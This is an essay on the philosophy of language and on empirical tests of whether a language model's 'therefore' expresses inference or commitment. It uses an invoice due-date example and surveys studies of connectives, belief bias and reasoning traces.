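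The third sense concerns what other people may now demand of the speaker. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad summarises the philosopher Robert Brandom's detailed account of this in order to test a chatbot against it. For Brandom, anyone who asserts something undertakes a commitment, which is a normative status, not a thought or a feeling. It is a little like a debt, which a person can owe without thinking about it. Listeners keep a kind of score of a speaker's commitments, work out the consequences, and press her when her commitments conflict. Brandom pairs commitment with entitlement, roughly the standing to make a claim, which a speaker can lose when someone shows that the claim is incompatible with something else she accepts.

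A speaker's commitments also go beyond what she avows. If the clerk writes that payment is due on 2 April, she is committed to a payment on 3 April being late, though she never mentioned it. If someone shows her that the supplier counts the 30 days from delivery, she loses her entitlement to 2 April until she can answer the point. (The commitment that Hlobil and others attach to inference belongs to the act of inferring. Brandom's belongs to the public act of asserting.)

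A "therefore" can express taking premises to support a conclusion in one sense and not in another. Suppose a supplier's billing program sends a customer the message "We did not receive your payment within 30 days. Therefore we have added a late fee." Nobody at the company has thought about this customer, so the word did not come from anyone's taking a missed deadline to support the fee. But if her money arrived on day 29, she can hold the company to the reason it gave and insist that it remove the fee.

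In the first sense, the "Therefore" in the model's invoice text expresses taking the premises to support the conclusion only if something in the model amounts to taking them that way and led it to print the word. The second sense seems easier to satisfy, because any English reader will get the impression that the writer accepts the inference. But a convention governs people who use a word, and some philosophers deny that a model uses words at all. In the third sense, the word expresses a commitment only if the reader can hold somebody to it.

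### An actor, a quotation and a pupil

An actor playing a clerk says, "Therefore payment is due on 2 April." He may understand the calculation and may even have checked it during rehearsals, but he says the line because it is in the script. If the playwright had written 5 April, he would have said that. The audience knows this, so they understand that the character has drawn a conclusion, and nobody can ask the actor to defend the date. The actor may take the premises to support the conclusion, but that isn't why he says "therefore", and saying it doesn't commit him to the conclusion.

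When a lecturer puts a rival's proof on a slide to show a gap in it, the "therefore" in the proof keeps its meaning and still commits the rival to the inference. The lecturer rejects that inference and is committed only to having quoted the proof accurately.

A pupil who recites "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" may have committed herself to what she says, like the student who copies a proof from the board, since she is neither acting in a play nor using quotation marks. But she says "therefore" because it comes next in the passage she memorised. If the textbook had misprinted the second premise as "Socrates is a stone", she would have recited the same conclusion.

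A model that prints the invoice text is not quoting in this sense, since nothing in the text attributes it to anyone else. When a user asks for a scene about a clerk, the model may be like the actor. Ordinarily it looks most like the pupil, except that a pupil who can only recite could not deal with an invoice she had never seen. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, describe a more capable pupil, who has seen so many worked examples that she can solve a new problem in the same format by matching it to them. In their view, this is how models do well on reasoning tests, and a change of format may defeat a model where a person would adapt.

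This pupil is harder to classify than the one who recites. She puts "therefore" in the right place in new problems, so something about each problem guides her, though it may not be what makes the answer correct. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would wonder whether he had been reusing questions. But the paper also warns against concluding too much from a single failure, which may have another cause. For instance, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few fragments, not as letters.

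### Learning a word by imitation

Grzankowski and colleagues describe an "etiological strategy", which uses the causal history of a model's behaviour to undermine claims about its mind. They think it poses a serious challenge but is not decisive. Some people think this history settles whether a model's "therefore" expresses an inference, because the model prints the word where people used to write it and nothing else is needed to explain why it appears.

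One reason to agree with them is that people also learn "therefore" by imitation. Children pick up "so" and "because" from adults, and law students learn where to write "it follows that" by reading judgments. If a word learned by copying could not express a state of mind, no human "therefore" would express one. The pupil may recite her syllogism on Monday without understanding it, and by Friday see why the conclusion follows. On both days she says a sentence she learned by copying, but what leads her to say it is different.

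The comparison with children has limits. A child can probably infer before she learns the word "so", and she then attaches the word to something she already does. Smithies' toddler, for example, hears the front door and says "Dada!" A model has to acquire both the word and any ability to infer in training, and it could master the word first. An adult stranger's "therefore" is good evidence of an inference partly because few people learn to use the word well without being able to infer. That reason doesn't apply to a model.

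### Words without intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the question of what a model's "therefore" expresses shouldn't arise. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that models lack these intentions.

Their argument starts with ambiguous words. A woman sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false, although her listeners would naturally interpret her as saying something true. So her intention helps determine what "bat" means in her sentence.

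"Therefore" seems to need an intention for the same reason, since the premises it refers back to can be ambiguous, as in Kocurek and Pavese's umbrella example. If a model printed that text with no intention, on Hattangadi and Schoubye's view there would be no fact about which premises "therefore" referred to. The problem is easy to miss in the invoice text because only one reading is natural.

Hattangadi and Schoubye think the point extends to every word, because the same marks could belong to countless possible languages and only a speaker's attitudes can determine which one she is using. The speaker only needs to have concepts corresponding to her words and thoughts that explain why she says what she says. These attitudes needn't be conscious or elaborate.

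They give several reasons why a model lacks even these attitudes. The process that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency, without regard to meaning. The model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers (a vector), whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training adjusts the model only to predict tokens. And because a program draws tokens at random, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas a person usually chooses between different ways of saying the same thing.

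The claim about vectors is true only of the first stage of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer updates a word's vector with information from the words before it, so "bat" gets one vector after a passage about caves and another after a passage about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye also object that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, but the same is presumably true of brain activity. They themselves explain a person's implicit beliefs by internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. Researchers can investigate whether a model contains such units.

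Hattangadi and Schoubye also reply to the view that a model can inherit the meanings of its words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still refer to him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. Saul Kripke's example of someone who lacks this intention is a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. Unlike the aardvark's owner, a model keeps using "therefore" much as English speakers do. The dispute is about whether continuing to use the word this way can amount to an intention or make one unnecessary.

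Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, because the machine preserves what the author wrote. They think a model's output is more like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Readers give the trail an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and they may learn something true this way. A user could read the invoice text like this, count the days and pay on time.

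But the ant's trail resembles English by accident, while a model's text resembles it because of how people have used English. Hattangadi and Schoubye try to show that this difference doesn't matter by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts also had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning.

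It is hard to imagine "therefore" having a different meaning in the same texts. If a community used it to mean "nevertheless", its members would put it between different sentences, and a model trained on their texts would learn different weights. The texts could stay the same only if many other words changed meaning to compensate. That may be possible, but some philosophers would say that a word with the same place in the same pattern of reasoning still means "therefore".

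### Meaning from a role in inference

Brandom holds that a claim's meaning lies in its role in inference, which consists of what follows from it, what counts as a reason for it and what it rules out. That role depends on what else one accepts. "It's red" is a reason to think a fruit is ripe if one takes it to be a raspberry, but unripe if one takes it to be a blackberry. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think this theory suits language models because it explains meaning without first asking about a speaker's intentions.

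Arai and Tsugawa emphasise what Brandom calls material inference, in which people go straight from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit" without the extra premise that all apples are fruit. They think that models learn such steps directly from how people write. On this approach, a model's "therefore" would mean the same as a person's if it played the same role. That role presumably includes giving up the conclusion when a premise turns out false.

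Hattangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of "and". Even if its meaning comes from two rules, one that leads from A and B to "A and B" and one that leads back to each of them, those rules define the word only if A and B stand for propositions. An electronic AND-gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, has the same structure, but nobody thinks it means "and". The objection also applies to "therefore", since a conclusion can't follow from premises that mean nothing. To answer it, Arai and Tsugawa would have to show that "The invoice is dated 3 March" also gets its meaning from its role.

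A model trained on altered texts in which apples were always rainbow-coloured would probably output that apples are rainbow-coloured, and Arai and Tsugawa accept that models have access to the truth only through the people who provide their training. They suggest that people's ratings of a model's responses establish which outputs are correct. But Brandom distinguishes between what people do and what they ought to do. If raters liked a confident "Therefore" before a wrong date, their approval would not make the date follow from the premises.

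Arai and Tsugawa also interpret a model's output "P is true" as expressing the model's internal state of commitment to P. This fits poorly with Brandom's view of commitment as a status. A theory based on such statuses might explain how a model's "therefore" could be meaningful, but not whether it expressed any state of the model. Arai and Tsugawa leave open what would justify counting models as reasoning with concepts, and they note that Brandom's theory deals with separate propositions while a network processes continuous quantities.

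### The appearance of reasoning, and beliefs

Floridi and colleagues focus more on the process that produces the words than on what the words mean. They discuss abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to something that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Inference to the best explanation adds a comparison between rival hypotheses. They argue that models produce text that resembles such reasoning without doing any. People's explanations tend to contain "because", "thus" and "therefore", so a model's explanations contain them too.

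In an invented example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery and thick engine oil, then adds that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely cause. But the user has described almost nothing. The model uses the phrase where a mechanic would, but without the information a mechanic would rely on. A copied "therefore" might look like this, though an invented reply can't show that models actually write this way.

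Floridi and colleagues concede that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will answer "fire" in a causal sense, and not merely because the words occur together, since it has learned the causal relation as a linguistic association. In their view, models lack experience of the world, a way to check their explanations and an awareness of their own ignorance. These are good reasons to check a model's output, but weaker reasons to deny that it infers, since a hasty inference is still an inference.

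In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticize the cruder argument that models are just text predictors, which is close to the redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, they note, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also object to treating a model's mistakes as proof that it has no mind, since children give irrelevant answers and make things up too. Floridi and colleagues rely partly on mistakes, but mistakes can be good evidence about a particular ability. A child who accepts every misprinted version of a syllogism doesn't follow the syllogism, though she certainly has a mind.

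Cappelen and Dever themselves hold that models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and argue from these to beliefs, desires and the rest of a mental life. On their approach, one could begin by observing that the model worked out when payment was due. But a sceptic will not accept this as an observation. She will say that she saw three sentences, which the spreadsheet with a template could also have printed.

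Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They check whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories of mental representation. One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. A separate program could identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do represent the world. But belief and desire also involve dispositions to act, and they think it is still an open question whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals.

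Even if models have beliefs, a model could believe that the invoice is dated 3 March, that the term is 30 days and that payment is due on 2 April, and still print "Therefore" out of habit. A person can do the same to make a letter sound better. Having the beliefs makes it possible for "therefore" to express a taking in the first sense, but the word expresses one only if the model connects those beliefs in the right way and prints the word because of that connection.

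### A commitment with no state behind it

According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), philosophers mostly argue that models can't perform speech acts, such as promising or apologising, which people do by speaking, though some think models may be able to make assertions. An intermediate view is that a model's "therefore" carries the word's conventional commitment even though the model doesn't take the premises to support the conclusion.

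*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) helps make this plausible. The paper considers the argument that assertion requires intention and belief, so a system without them can't assert anything. Even if we accept this and call the system's output "quasi-assertion", people may still be able to learn from it much as they learn from assertions. The paper's example is an airport announcement, which counts as an assertion when an employee makes it. Passengers can rely on the announcement just as well when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker, so the employee's beliefs may play no part in how they get the information.

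"Therefore" is a harder case than a departure time. A user who counts the days herself can judge the step, so she doesn't need the model to have seen that it follows. But a reader who can't understand a proof normally relies on the writer to have seen that each line follows. If nobody has, she can rely on the "therefore" only to the extent that testing shows the system prints it where the premises support the conclusion.

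A commitment may also be a poor one if whoever makes it can't back it up. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines cases where a model promises something it can't do, such as printing "I'll remind you on 1 April" when it can't send reminders. Theorists of speech acts regard a promise as defective if the speaker can't carry it out. By analogy, a "therefore" would be defective if its user couldn't defend the step. Unlike the billing program, a model can at least print a defence when someone asks for one.

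Muhammad tested whether a model would do more than that. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation, partly on the ground that such companions give lonely people genuine comfort. He then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found that the companions worsen mental health. The model acknowledged that this conflicted with its earlier claim and would make a ban easier to defend. But it kept treating the evidence as hypothetical and never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a reasoner should revise her commitments but did not revise its own.

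This is one conversation, and the model's caution was reasonable, since Muhammad had only told it to suppose the studies. A person might also have answered with "if". A plain "I withdraw that" would not have shown much either. Brandom's standard would presumably require the withdrawal to change what the model does later. For example, after giving up the 30-day term, the model should stop using 2 April in its other calculations.

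If the "Therefore" in the invoice text does commit someone, it is not obvious whom. The model is a set of weights that can run in many conversations at once, and it may print 2 April in one and 2 May in another for the same invoice, so it is hard to see how it could be committed to both dates. The character it plays, the helpful assistant with a name and a manner, is a better candidate within a single conversation. Muhammad treats the replies he received as coming from one speaker because chatbots present themselves that way. But the character can't pay a late fee and may not remember the invoice tomorrow. The company that deploys the model can correct mistakes and pay compensation, much like the supplier with the billing program, though it has probably never seen the sentence and didn't choose the reason given in it. *Empty Commitments* mentions a distinction from research on software agents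 between what an agent can commit itself to and what it can commit others to, and a company could decide to let a model's words bind it, as some employees' words do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) places responsibility with people in any case, because they decide whether an output counts as a reason and bear the consequences of relying on it. On that view, a user who relies on the "Therefore" to schedule her payment may be responsible for a step she neither wrote nor checked.

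## Testing whether a model's "therefore" tracks support

If a model's use of "therefore" depends on something that amounts to taking premises to support a conclusion, the word should become less likely when the premises no longer support the conclusion. If the model prints it only because writers tend to put it before a result, it should appear in any text that looks like an argument, even a bad one. Researchers can test this without first settling whether a model has beliefs or who is responsible for what it writes.

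A spreadsheet formula could print "Therefore" only when the stated due date equals the invoice date plus the payment term. It would track support perfectly without taking any premise to support a conclusion, so a model's passing this test doesn't show that it does either. A misplaced "therefore" doesn't rule out that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion, since people also reason badly. But if a model's use of "therefore" didn't depend on support at all, readers could not use the word as a sign that the model takes the premises to support the conclusion.

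### The odds of "therefore" before a good and a bad conclusion

The first test changes one premise and leaves the conclusion alone. An investigator shows a model this text and asks which word belongs in the gap:

> The invoice is dated 3 March. Payment is due 30 days after the invoice date. ____ payment is due on 2 April.

She then changes "30 days" to "60 days", which moves the correct due date to 2 May, and asks again. Each time she records the probability of "Therefore" and the probability of a contrasting word such as "Nevertheless", which would suit a supplier who wants payment on 2 April in spite of the usual term. She needs the contrasting word because a model may simply favour "Therefore", and its probability alone doesn't separate this general preference from a response to the premises. The usual way to combine the two figures is to take the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm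 of the first probability divided by the second. With invented figures, the result might be:

| Payment term | "Therefore" | "Nevertheless" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.30 | 0.02 | ln(0.30 / 0.02) = 2.71 |
| 60 days | 0.06 | 0.12 | ln(0.06 / 0.12) = −0.69 |

Removing the support lowers the log-odds by 3.40. The odds of "Therefore" against "Nevertheless" drop from 15:1 to 1:2, a factor of 30. A model that filled the gap out of habit might give log-odds of 2.71 in both cases, a shift of zero, even though it would favor "Therefore" before the correct date as strongly as a model that tracks support.

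Filling a gap is a judgement about a finished text, whereas a model that writes the invoice text itself prints "Therefore" before there is any date to judge. To test the word as the model uses it in writing, the investigator can multiply two probabilities, that of "Therefore" after the premises and that of the conclusion after the premises and "Therefore". She does the same for "Nevertheless" and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

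ln [ P(T | premises) × P(c | premises, T) ] − ln [ P(N | premises) × P(c | premises, N) ]

Here T and N are the two words, and c is the conclusion. Much of the shift may come from the second factor in each product, because "2 April" is a poor continuation of "Therefore payment is due on" when the term is 60 days. The model's choice of date would then depend on the premises, but its choice of "Therefore" might not.

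A single pair of invoices also proves little, since "3 March", "30 days" and "2 April" may have appeared together in the model's training data. The investigator needs many pairs with unusual dates and terms, as well as changes that should make no difference, such as a new supplier's name. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defines two measures that fit this purpose. The first requires that changes to a text that preserve its logic move the probabilities of the next token by no more than a small amount ε. The second requires that whenever y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens, the model gives y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x, however x is worded. A model that gave the right date a probability of at least 0.97 on every invoice would satisfy this requirement with δ = 0.03 for that kind of step.

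Højer reports no experiments and thinks that even a good score would show only that a model's probabilities are stable. In Højer's view, text that resembles reasoning reflects regularities in the training data, because nothing in training enforces logic. The training objective doesn't enforce logic, but as Millière and Buckner point out, it doesn't settle what a network has learned to do. If a model's probabilities conformed to a rule through every rewording and new case, calling this a regularity would not by itself distinguish the model from someone who follows the rule.

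### What models have learned about connectives

Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) ran an early form of the first test in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*. They examined eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, which learn by filling in hidden words and so can use the text on both sides of a gap. The test used 30 pairs of passages that psychologists had designed for testing people. In one pair, Mr. Brown plans to look for new glasses and new shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. He then heads for the optician in one version and for the shoe store in the other. A model passed if it preferred "so" or "therefore" in the first version and "however", "instead" or "nevertheless" in the second.

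Guessing would get both versions of a pair right about 25% of the time. Seven of the models got both right between 0% and 10% of the time, and the largest ALBERT model did so 30% of the time. The smallest ALBERT model chose correctly in 90% of the passages that called for a contrasting word and 10% of those that called for "so" or "therefore", but it never got both versions of a pair right. It must have chosen the same kind of word for both versions every time, so the difference between the optician and the shoe store had no effect on its choice.

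The same models looked better on ordinary text. Pandia and colleagues hid the connectives in 17,476 passages from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked how sentences relate. The models picked the original word out of 66 candidates 42% to 66% of the time. On words that introduce a result, such as "so", "thus" and "therefore", they were right only 9% to 34% of the time, and the BERT and RoBERTa models often chose "and" instead. Ordinary text offers many cues to a connective besides the relation between the sentences, and the controlled pairs remove most of them. These models are tiny by current standards, and the passages about Mr. Brown explain an action rather than argue for a conclusion. Still, the study is a good reason not to infer that a model's "therefore" tracks support because the model uses the word fluently.

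Later studies often work in the opposite direction, supplying the connective and testing what a model concludes from it. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) uses nonsense words for this. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables. A model has no facts about wugs, so it has to rely on "because" and the other ordinary words in the sentence. *WUGNECTIVES* tests 17 models with up to 14 billion weights on 8,880 prompts, which cover 41 connectives, including "so", "therefore" and "thus".

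On connectives that express a cause or a result, 13 of the 17 models beat the chance score of 50% by at least five percentage points. Only one, a model fine-tuned on reasoning text from the larger DeepSeek-R1, scored above 75% on both kinds. All 17 were at chance on words such as "although" and "nevertheless". A hearer can also infer from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables, but the models often did worse than chance on sentences that opened with "although". Scores rose when Brubaker and colleagues replaced the nonsense words with real things, such as mangos and kale. Larger models then did better than smaller ones, which they had not done with the nonsense words. Knowledge about real things can therefore make up for a weak grasp of the connective.

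These results complicate the log-odds test. If a model handles "therefore" fairly well and "nevertheless" badly, part of a shift in the log-odds may reflect its trouble with "nevertheless". An investigator should repeat the test with several contrasting words and with a neutral one such as "Also".

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, asked Llama 3 and Mistral to complete sentences with "able" or "unable". In "She breaks rules, so she was ____ to join the team", the right word is "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" makes it "able", and so does changing the first clause to "She did not break rules". The right word depends on both the connective and the first clause, so a model can't succeed by always pairing "so" with "able". With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 scored 0.96 and Mistral 0.80 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The test set had only 30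 items, and ChatGPT wrote the sentences, which may make them more uniform than ordinary prose.

Success on these tasks shows that "so" affects how a model interprets what it reads, but not that the model would write "so" in the right places. Someone who knew what "therefore" commits a speaker to could work out what the speaker must think about wugs and still use the word carelessly.

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, studied arguments that models wrote themselves. Five models each answered 12 logic problems about coloured marbles five times. For all 300 responses, two trained annotators judged separately whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was sound. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, so guessing would give about 50% correct answers. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights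 answered 46.7% correctly, but none of its reasoning was sound. Mistral answered 55.0% correctly, and its reasoning was sound in 25.0% of responses.

One response from the largest Llama 2 model uses "therefore" correctly in an argument that fails. The premises are that a box has a pink marble if and only if it has an olive one, that an olive marble requires a brown one, and that the box has either a brown or a black marble but not both. The model reasoned from pink to olive to brown, and then validly concluded that if there is a pink marble, there *therefore* cannot be a black one. But the model had been asked whether the box must contain either a pink or a black marble but not both, and it wrongly answered that it must. A box with only a brown marble satisfies all the premises and contains neither a pink nor a black one. The annotators could find this error only by comparing what the "therefore"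 had established with what the model had been asked.

Explanations of correct answers may nonetheless use causal words such as "therefore" and "because" more often. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that sorted teachers' and pupils' classroom remarks into categories. Explanations of correct answers contained 0.18 causal words per 100 words, against 0.12 for incorrect ones, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.015). But causal words were rare in both groups, at about one in 560 words and one in 830. Explanations of correct answers were also generally shorter, which could raise their rate even if each contained no more causal words than the others.

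### When a believable conclusion attracts the word

A conclusion can seem right because it follows or because it is plausible anyway. Consider this argument:

> All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly.

The conclusion doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. But many people accept the argument because they already believe that roses fade. Psychologists call this belief bias. According to *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which looked for the same bias in language models, a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues found that people tended to judge believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid.

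*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments of this type, 76 of them valid. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted, by 10.81 percentage points on average. This gap, a measure of belief bias, was below 2 points for the best models and as large as 46.9 points for weaker ones.

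The human results count against treating belief bias as evidence that a model only imitates reasoning. Someone who accepts the argument about roses is wrong about the support, like the clerk who arrives at 3 April, but she is not copying anyone's style. The bias shows that something besides support affects the judgement, and this can happen whether or not the reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion.

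These experiments asked for judgements of validity, and a model could judge validity well while still printing "therefore" before whatever sounded plausible. The log-odds test can measure the two influences together. Suppliers often allow 30 days, so 2 April may look like the right due date for an invoice of 3 March whatever the invoice says. The investigator can combine each payment term with each due date. In the table below, the figures for 2 April are the ones from the earlier example, and those for 2 May are also invented:

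| Payment term | Log-odds before "2 April" | Log-odds before "2 May" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.71 (supported) | −1.90 (unsupported) |
| 60 days | −0.69 (unsupported) | 1.50 (supported) |

Support from the premises raises either date's log-odds by 3.40. The more familiar date gets a further 1.21, whether or not the premises support it. This imaginary model's "therefore" would mostly follow support, with some bias towards the more familiar date. If the effect of support were near zero and the effect of familiarity were unchanged, the word would follow plausibility alone.

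### Drawing the conclusion and denying the support

The second test uses Hlobil's observation that it is absurd to infer something while judging that the premises don't support it. The investigator presents three sentences:

- The invoice is dated 3 March, therefore payment is due on 2 April, but the invoice date is no reason to think so.
- The invoice is dated 3 March and payment is due on 2 April, but the invoice date is no reason to think so.
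- The clerk wrote that the invoice is dated 3 March and that payment is therefore due on 2 April, but the invoice date is no reason to think so.

Only the sentence that uses "therefore" in the speaker's own voice is absurd. The sentence with "and" reports two facts and denies a link between them, and the one about the clerk criticises somebody else's reasoning. A model sensitive to what "therefore" commits a speaker to should reject only the absurd sentence. If it rejects all three, it is probably reacting to the phrase "no reason to think so". If it accepts all three, it may be insensitive to what "therefore" adds.

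Wording can affect such judgements in unexpected ways. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) gave several OpenAI models and Llama 2 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. People found the task easy and labelled 97.55% of the pairs correctly, but most of the models did worse. Some pairs used words like "allegedly", as in "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home", which leaves open whether they were inhabiting it. On these pairs, an early version of GPT-4 was right 70% of the time, and every other model scored between 4.67% and 38%.

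The researchers then put the first sentence inside a longer one that takes it for granted, so that "A balloon hit a light post" became "She realized that a balloon hit a light post". This doesn't change what follows, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to answer that the second sentence was true, even when that was wrong. ChatGPT also tended to make this mistake after phrases such as "I suspect that", which don't take the sentence for granted. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, both kinds of phrase instead made it less likely to say that the second sentence followed.

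Basmov and colleagues did not test the absurd sentence itself, and they used models from 2023. GPT-4 was already much better than its predecessors. One version scored 100% on the simplest pairs, where no older model exceeded 53%. But if a phrase like "She realized that" could push a model towards accepting a conclusion, a phrase like "no reason to think so" might push another model towards rejecting a sentence. For this reason, the investigator needs the two sentences that aren't absurd.

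Even a model that rejects only the right sentence has shown no more than knowledge of the word, since a linguist could make the same judgement about a language she has never argued in. A more demanding test would use the model's own conclusions. The investigator would wait for the model to write, in the course of its own work, that the payment term doesn't settle the date, then measure whether "Therefore payment is due on 2 April" becomes less likely in the rest of its text. If the probability stayed the same, the denial and the "Therefore" would not conflict in the way they would in a person.

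### Replacing or removing the word in reasoning text

The third test changes a connective that a model has already written and measures the effect on the final answer. In *Where Reasoning Breaks*, Park and Lei (2026) had a model solve logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic set. They replaced one connective in its reasoning text with another, chosen at random, and let the model continue from there. Of the runs that had originally reached the right answer, 41.1% reached a wrong one after the change, while 16.2% of the runs that had been wrong reached the right one.

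Changing any word might derail a long calculation, so Park and Lei compared several replacements on a set of deduction problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models:

| Replacement of a single token | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A connective by a random connective | 22.8% |
| A connective by one of the same kind, such as "but" by "however" | 21.7% |
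| Another token, at a point where the model was uncertain, by a random token | 13.0% |

Connectives clearly matter more than other uncertain tokens. Park and Lei conclude that the choice of connective directs the logical course of the reasoning, but the second row of the table doesn't fit this well. "But" and "however" express nearly the same relation, yet swapping words of the same kind did almost as much damage as swapping words at random. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from disturbing the text at a sensitive place, and only about one percentage point from changing the relation the word expresses.

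Park and Lei's strongest evidence that the relation matters comes from cases where the model corrected a mistake after a connective was replaced. When they replaced a causal word such as "therefore" with one that introduces an example, the small model Gemma 3 corrected 38.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 26.9% when they used a contrasting word. Perhaps the model had printed "therefore" too early, and a different word let it keep working on the problem. They also report that 61.0% of the corrections in which the kind of connective changed started from a causal word. That figure is hard to interpret because causal words are common in deductive text, so many of the replaced connectives must have been causal.

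Park and Lei also measured how uncertain models are when they choose a connective, using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Connectives made up roughly 4% to 7% of all tokens, but they were 2.0 to 5.8 times as common among the most uncertain tokens. In most of the uncertain cases, another connective was among the five most likely tokens. Park and Lei think the model is choosing between different directions for its reasoning, but sometimes it may only be choosing between synonyms. In the invented figures from the first section, the model gave "Therefore" a probability of 0.6 and "So" 0.25. This looks like uncertainty, even though the model has a 0.85 probability of announcing a result with one of the two words. Investigators should add up the probabilities of synonyms before measuring entropy.

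"Therefore" matters much less in a finished text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models complete reasoning texts and had them extract the answers. Deleting all the ordinary language lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. When the remaining lines were also put in arbitrary order, models still answered 83% of the problems correctly. They did need the numbers and the stated answer. In the invoice example, a model that finds "2 April" in its context window can repeat the date whether or not "Therefore" precedes it. Park and Lei's replacements had larger effects because the model still had to write the rest of the reasoning.

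Other researchers prevent a model from printing certain words. Qian and colleagues, as described in the first section, found that scores fell when they suppressed words such as "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, banned 17 words, including "wait", "but", "however" and "maybe", and found little harm. QwQ-32B's score rose from 91.25% to 95.50% on one mathematics competition and fell from 73.33% to 71.33% on a harder one, while its reasoning text became 30% and 16% shorter, respectively. Their list didn't include "so" or "therefore". This might mean that models need words for drawing a conclusion but not words for hesitating. But Qian and colleagues suppressed both kinds together, so neither experiment isolates the effect of "therefore".

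Qian and colleagues also appended one of these words, such as "So" or "Hmm", to a model's answer and let the model continue. This generally raised its scores when they allowed it enough extra text. "Hmm" expresses no relation between premises and a conclusion, so the benefit may come from prompting the model to continue. "Therefore" might improve a model's answers for the same reason.

The position of the word could help to separate these explanations. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the point where the probability of the answer suddenly jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to lead to a new idea, and afterwards it tends to introduce a check of a result the model already has. The same method could work for "therefore" in the invoice text. If "2 April" is already by far the most likely date before the model prints "Therefore", the word introduces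 a result that was already settled. If the date becomes likely only afterwards, the word, or the text it leads to, may help to produce the result.

A word tends to have a high probability wherever a model prints it, so a high probability there doesn't show that the model uses the word indiscriminately. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports that models gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 at the places where they printed it, and treats this as a sign of overconfidence. To find out whether models use "wait" or "therefore" indiscriminately, one would also need the word's probability at places where it doesn't belong.

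### Training on text without such words

If words like "therefore" were what made reasoning text useful, a model that learned from text without them should reason worse. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a model on 4,618 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and then repeated the training with altered copies of the same solutions. Their results are average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

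| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered solutions | 66.3% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |

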